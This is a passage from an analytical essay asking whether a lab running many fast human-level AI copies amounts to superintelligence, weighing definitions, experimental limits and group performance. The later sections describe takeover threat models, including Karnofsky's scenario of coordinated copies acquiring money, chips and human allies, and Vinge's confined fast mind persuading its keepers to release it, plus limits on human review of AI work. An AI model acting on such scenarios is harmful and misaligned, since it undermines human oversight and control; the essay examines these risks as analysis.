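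Genewein and colleagues suggest that a lab could still reach superintelligence by running more and faster copies, even if each one stayed near human level. This seems right for the many tasks that need no new concepts. It is harder to see how more copies would help with tasks that do need them, since dividing up the work would not help the copies find a concept that none of them can form. But the claim that models cannot form new concepts is speculative. Most people also get nearly all their concepts from others, and a model that controlled a laboratory could learn from raw observations as scientists do.

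Experiments are a more certain limit. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world may limit even millions of fast copies. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip observing it.

This is a problem for DeepMind's definition, which requires a superintelligence to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time a large group of experts would need. If a ten-year medical project includes two years of following patients, no number of copies can complete it in one year. A far more intelligent system couldn't either, unless it found a way to get the answer from shorter experiments. Read strictly, the definition would mean that no system could count as superintelligent in much of medicine. It seems more reasonable to compare only the time spent thinking.

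How much extra researchers contribute is also uncertain. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared several lists of major scientific and technological advances and calculated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, which would mean the total number of advances stayed roughly the same. One explanation is that scientists can read only a tiny part of what others publish, so most extra work goes unnoticed. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one doubted that science would keep its present pace with only as many scientists as there were in the 1700s. That last point is persuasive, so extra researchers probably do help, but by much less than their numbers suggest.

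### What copies can do that employees cannot

A lab can run copies that differ from one another. It can train one copy in, say, contract law, and duplicate that specialist a thousand times when there is a lot of legal work. It can also combine models from separate training runs. These models should have somewhat different blind spots, but the lab has to pay for each run.

Copies can share experience much more fully than people can. A surgeon who retires takes most of her skill with her, while a lab can store everything a copy saw and did and use it to train the others. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a model learning from a record of another agent's decisions may draw the wrong lessons, because the record may not include what that agent knew when it acted.

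A fleet could also have fewer layers of management. If every manager in a company supervises eight people, information passes through five steps between the bottom and the top of a 30,000-person company (8^5 = 32,768). If each step preserves 90 percent of what matters, 59 percent reaches the top. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can communicate directly with every worker. It might do this by running copies of itself, which would all have the same aims.

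These advantages partly conflict. The more the copies share, the more alike they become, and an AI chief executive whose deputies are copies of itself will hear few objections. A lab would have to keep some of its copies different, much as some companies ask a separate team to attack a plan.

A well-organised fleet would probably outperform large companies at work it can divide up and check, including software and much of engineering. There is much less evidence that it would outperform them at virtually all tasks. Vaid's networks of 256 agents were far smaller than the fleets people have in mind, and they all worked on short programming problems.

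### A dog's mind at high speed

Some people would not call the fleet superintelligent even if it outperformed every company. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs very fast. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. He imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If not, perhaps a thousand years of human thought would not add up to the insight of a real superintelligence.

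The comparison with dogs is a weaker objection than it looks, because dogs can't write anything down, so each one starts more or less where its parents did. People learn from books and build on them, which is how brains much like those of 10,000 years ago eventually produced modern physics. Many human-level copies could continue that process at high speed.

In theory, people have no such upper limit. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligence's, which no dog could do. In practice, this would take far too long to matter. GPT-5 probably needs at least 100 billion operations to produce one token, according to Epoch AI. A person doing one operation per second would need about 3,200 years to produce that token, and someone working 100 times as fast would need 32. So the difference between speed and quality may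 be only a matter of degree, but making up for a large difference in quality would take far more speed than anyone expects.

Humans also needed better brains first. Bostrom cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that human achievements owe a great deal to the human brain, and not just to membership of a huge society. Chimpanzees have never produced a written language, no matter how many of them there were. Nobody knows whether another such improvement is possible above the human level, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to do science were also about as intelligent as anything can be.

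Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a "Society of Mind" with many parts, some of them very competent in their own right. His objection therefore applies to a crowd of ordinary minds running fast, but not to every system with many parts.

### Is a country of geniuses enough?

Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The LessWrong forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that this falls well short of superintelligence. Its author takes superintelligence to mean, roughly, that intelligence beyond the human level brings much more power to shape the world, and that people can build it. The author expects such a system to develop advanced nanotechnology far sooner than a couple of decades from now, by getting around obstacles that would stop human researchers, while Amodei's forecasts are more modest.

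Several readers disagreed. One thought that a country of geniuses was clearly a superintelligence and that Amodei merely expected it to change the world more slowly. Another quoted Bostrom's three definitions and pointed out that none includes a particular effect on the world. That is a good objection to the post's title, because a definition of intelligence should not depend on whether nanotechnology turns out to be easy.

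The underlying disagreement is about how much can be gained from being smarter than a genius. One comment quotes an interview in which Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much better at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, because at some point somebody has to run the experiments and get the medicine through the regulatory system. Other commenters replied that people differ enormously in what they can achieve, even though their brains are similar in size and energy use. They took this as a sign that the limits are far away, and thought that a much smarter mind might need far fewer experiments.

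Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate drugs cures a disease, and that laboratories can test 100 a year. Testing them in random order would take about five years on average to find the cure. Making the researchers think 100 times as fast would not speed up the tests. A mind that could narrow the list to 50 candidates that included the cure would find it within six months. A large fleet of human-level copies might also shorten the list, by analysing old data more thoroughly than people have. How much further a smarter mind could shorten it is unknown and probably varies between fields.

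The lab in the four-premise argument is weaker than Amodei's "country of geniuses". Amodei assumes that each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while the argument requires only that each copy match a capable human. Anyone who thinks the country of geniuses is not a superintelligence should therefore think the lab is not one either.

### What groups achieve that no member can

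The main reply in favour of premise 4 is that human organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone. No individual could design and build an airliner, and a hospital treats far more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can. The airliner is no less an achievement because each engineer understood only a small part of it. If we judge a company by what it achieves, it seems arbitrary to judge a fleet of copies differently.

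The experiments that AI Impacts collected suggest a limit to what groups can add. In the 1932 study, groups were much more likely than individuals to solve the puzzles that some individuals could solve, but no group solved either of the two puzzles that every individual failed. In a 1952 study of games like Twenty Questions, groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. On the other hand, a 2010 study found that a group's success across different tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. These groups were small and had little time, so the results are weak evidence about an organisation that can spend ten years on a problem.

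Premise 4 is convincing for work like building an airliner, to which thousands of people can each contribute a part. Solving a hard puzzle is different because somebody has to have the idea that solves it, so the ability of the group's best member can decide whether the group succeeds at all.

A commenter on the AI Impacts article proposes a stricter standard, under which a system is superintelligent compared with people only if they can't find better ways to achieve its goals. No company meets this standard. A grandmaster should assume that a top chess program's strange move is good, but nobody needs to trust a company's decisions in that way. For example, share prices often rise as soon as a company dismisses its chief executive, because investors had long been able to see that keeping the executive was a mistake but could not profit from correcting it.

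A lab could partly test its fleet this way by asking experienced staff to suggest changes to the fleet's plans, trying the suggestions, and counting how many help. If a good engineer regularly improved the plans, the fleet would be more like a very productive company than a chess program. A fleet could fail this test and still outperform every company in the world.

### Which threshold matters for which purpose

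Whether the lab counts as a superintelligence depends mostly on whether the word means superior results or superior thinking. For practical decisions, it is more useful to assess the lab's power, research speed and quality of thought separately.

Human-level AIs may become powerful through numbers alone. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training it takes so much more computing power than running it that the company could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and recruit human allies.

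Karnofsky set aside why the copies would turn against people and asked only whether they could win if they did. He concluded that they could, even if they were no smarter than humans. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described this as an AI "population explosion", a danger in addition to superintelligent AI. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to his original post, argues that a takeover is plausible but that having hundreds of millions of copies is probably not critical to it. Coordination seems at least as important, since the copies would be much easier to stop if they did not act together.

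High speed could also be dangerous by itself. Vinge imagined a mind locked in a house, thinking a million times faster than its keepers. One day for the keepers would be about 2,700 years for the mind, surely enough time to think of "helpful advice" that would lead to its release. A government worried about power should therefore pay attention to how many copies a lab runs, how fast they are and which systems they can reach, even if each copy is unremarkable.

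A lab can also reach a threshold for research speed with models that are no cleverer than its staff. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI researchers that only equal the lab's best human make the lab's software improve 25 times as fast. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own, much lower threshold for faster research, although its newest model had not.

Quality of thought matters most for oversight. Suppose a lab runs a million copies at 50 times human speed, doing 50 million years of work each year. A thousand reviewers who can each check ten years of work in a year would see only 0.02 percent of it. But they would understand the work they checked, because a person could have produced it. With a quality superintelligence, the reviewers might not be able to follow the work, and hiring more of them would not solve the problem.

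A lab could also reach quality superintelligence first. It might train a model that has ideas beyond any human's but is so expensive to run that the lab can afford only ten slow copies. Those copies might transform physics, but they could not replace a large company's staff, and they would fail DeepMind's test on any project with too much routine work for them to finish.

If the fast human-level copies come first, they may not be the lab's best system for long. Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence can build the others leaves open how long that would take. A lab that does research 25 times as fast as human researchers would need two years to design a model that thinks better than any person if the humans would need 50 years, but 200 years if they would need 5,000.
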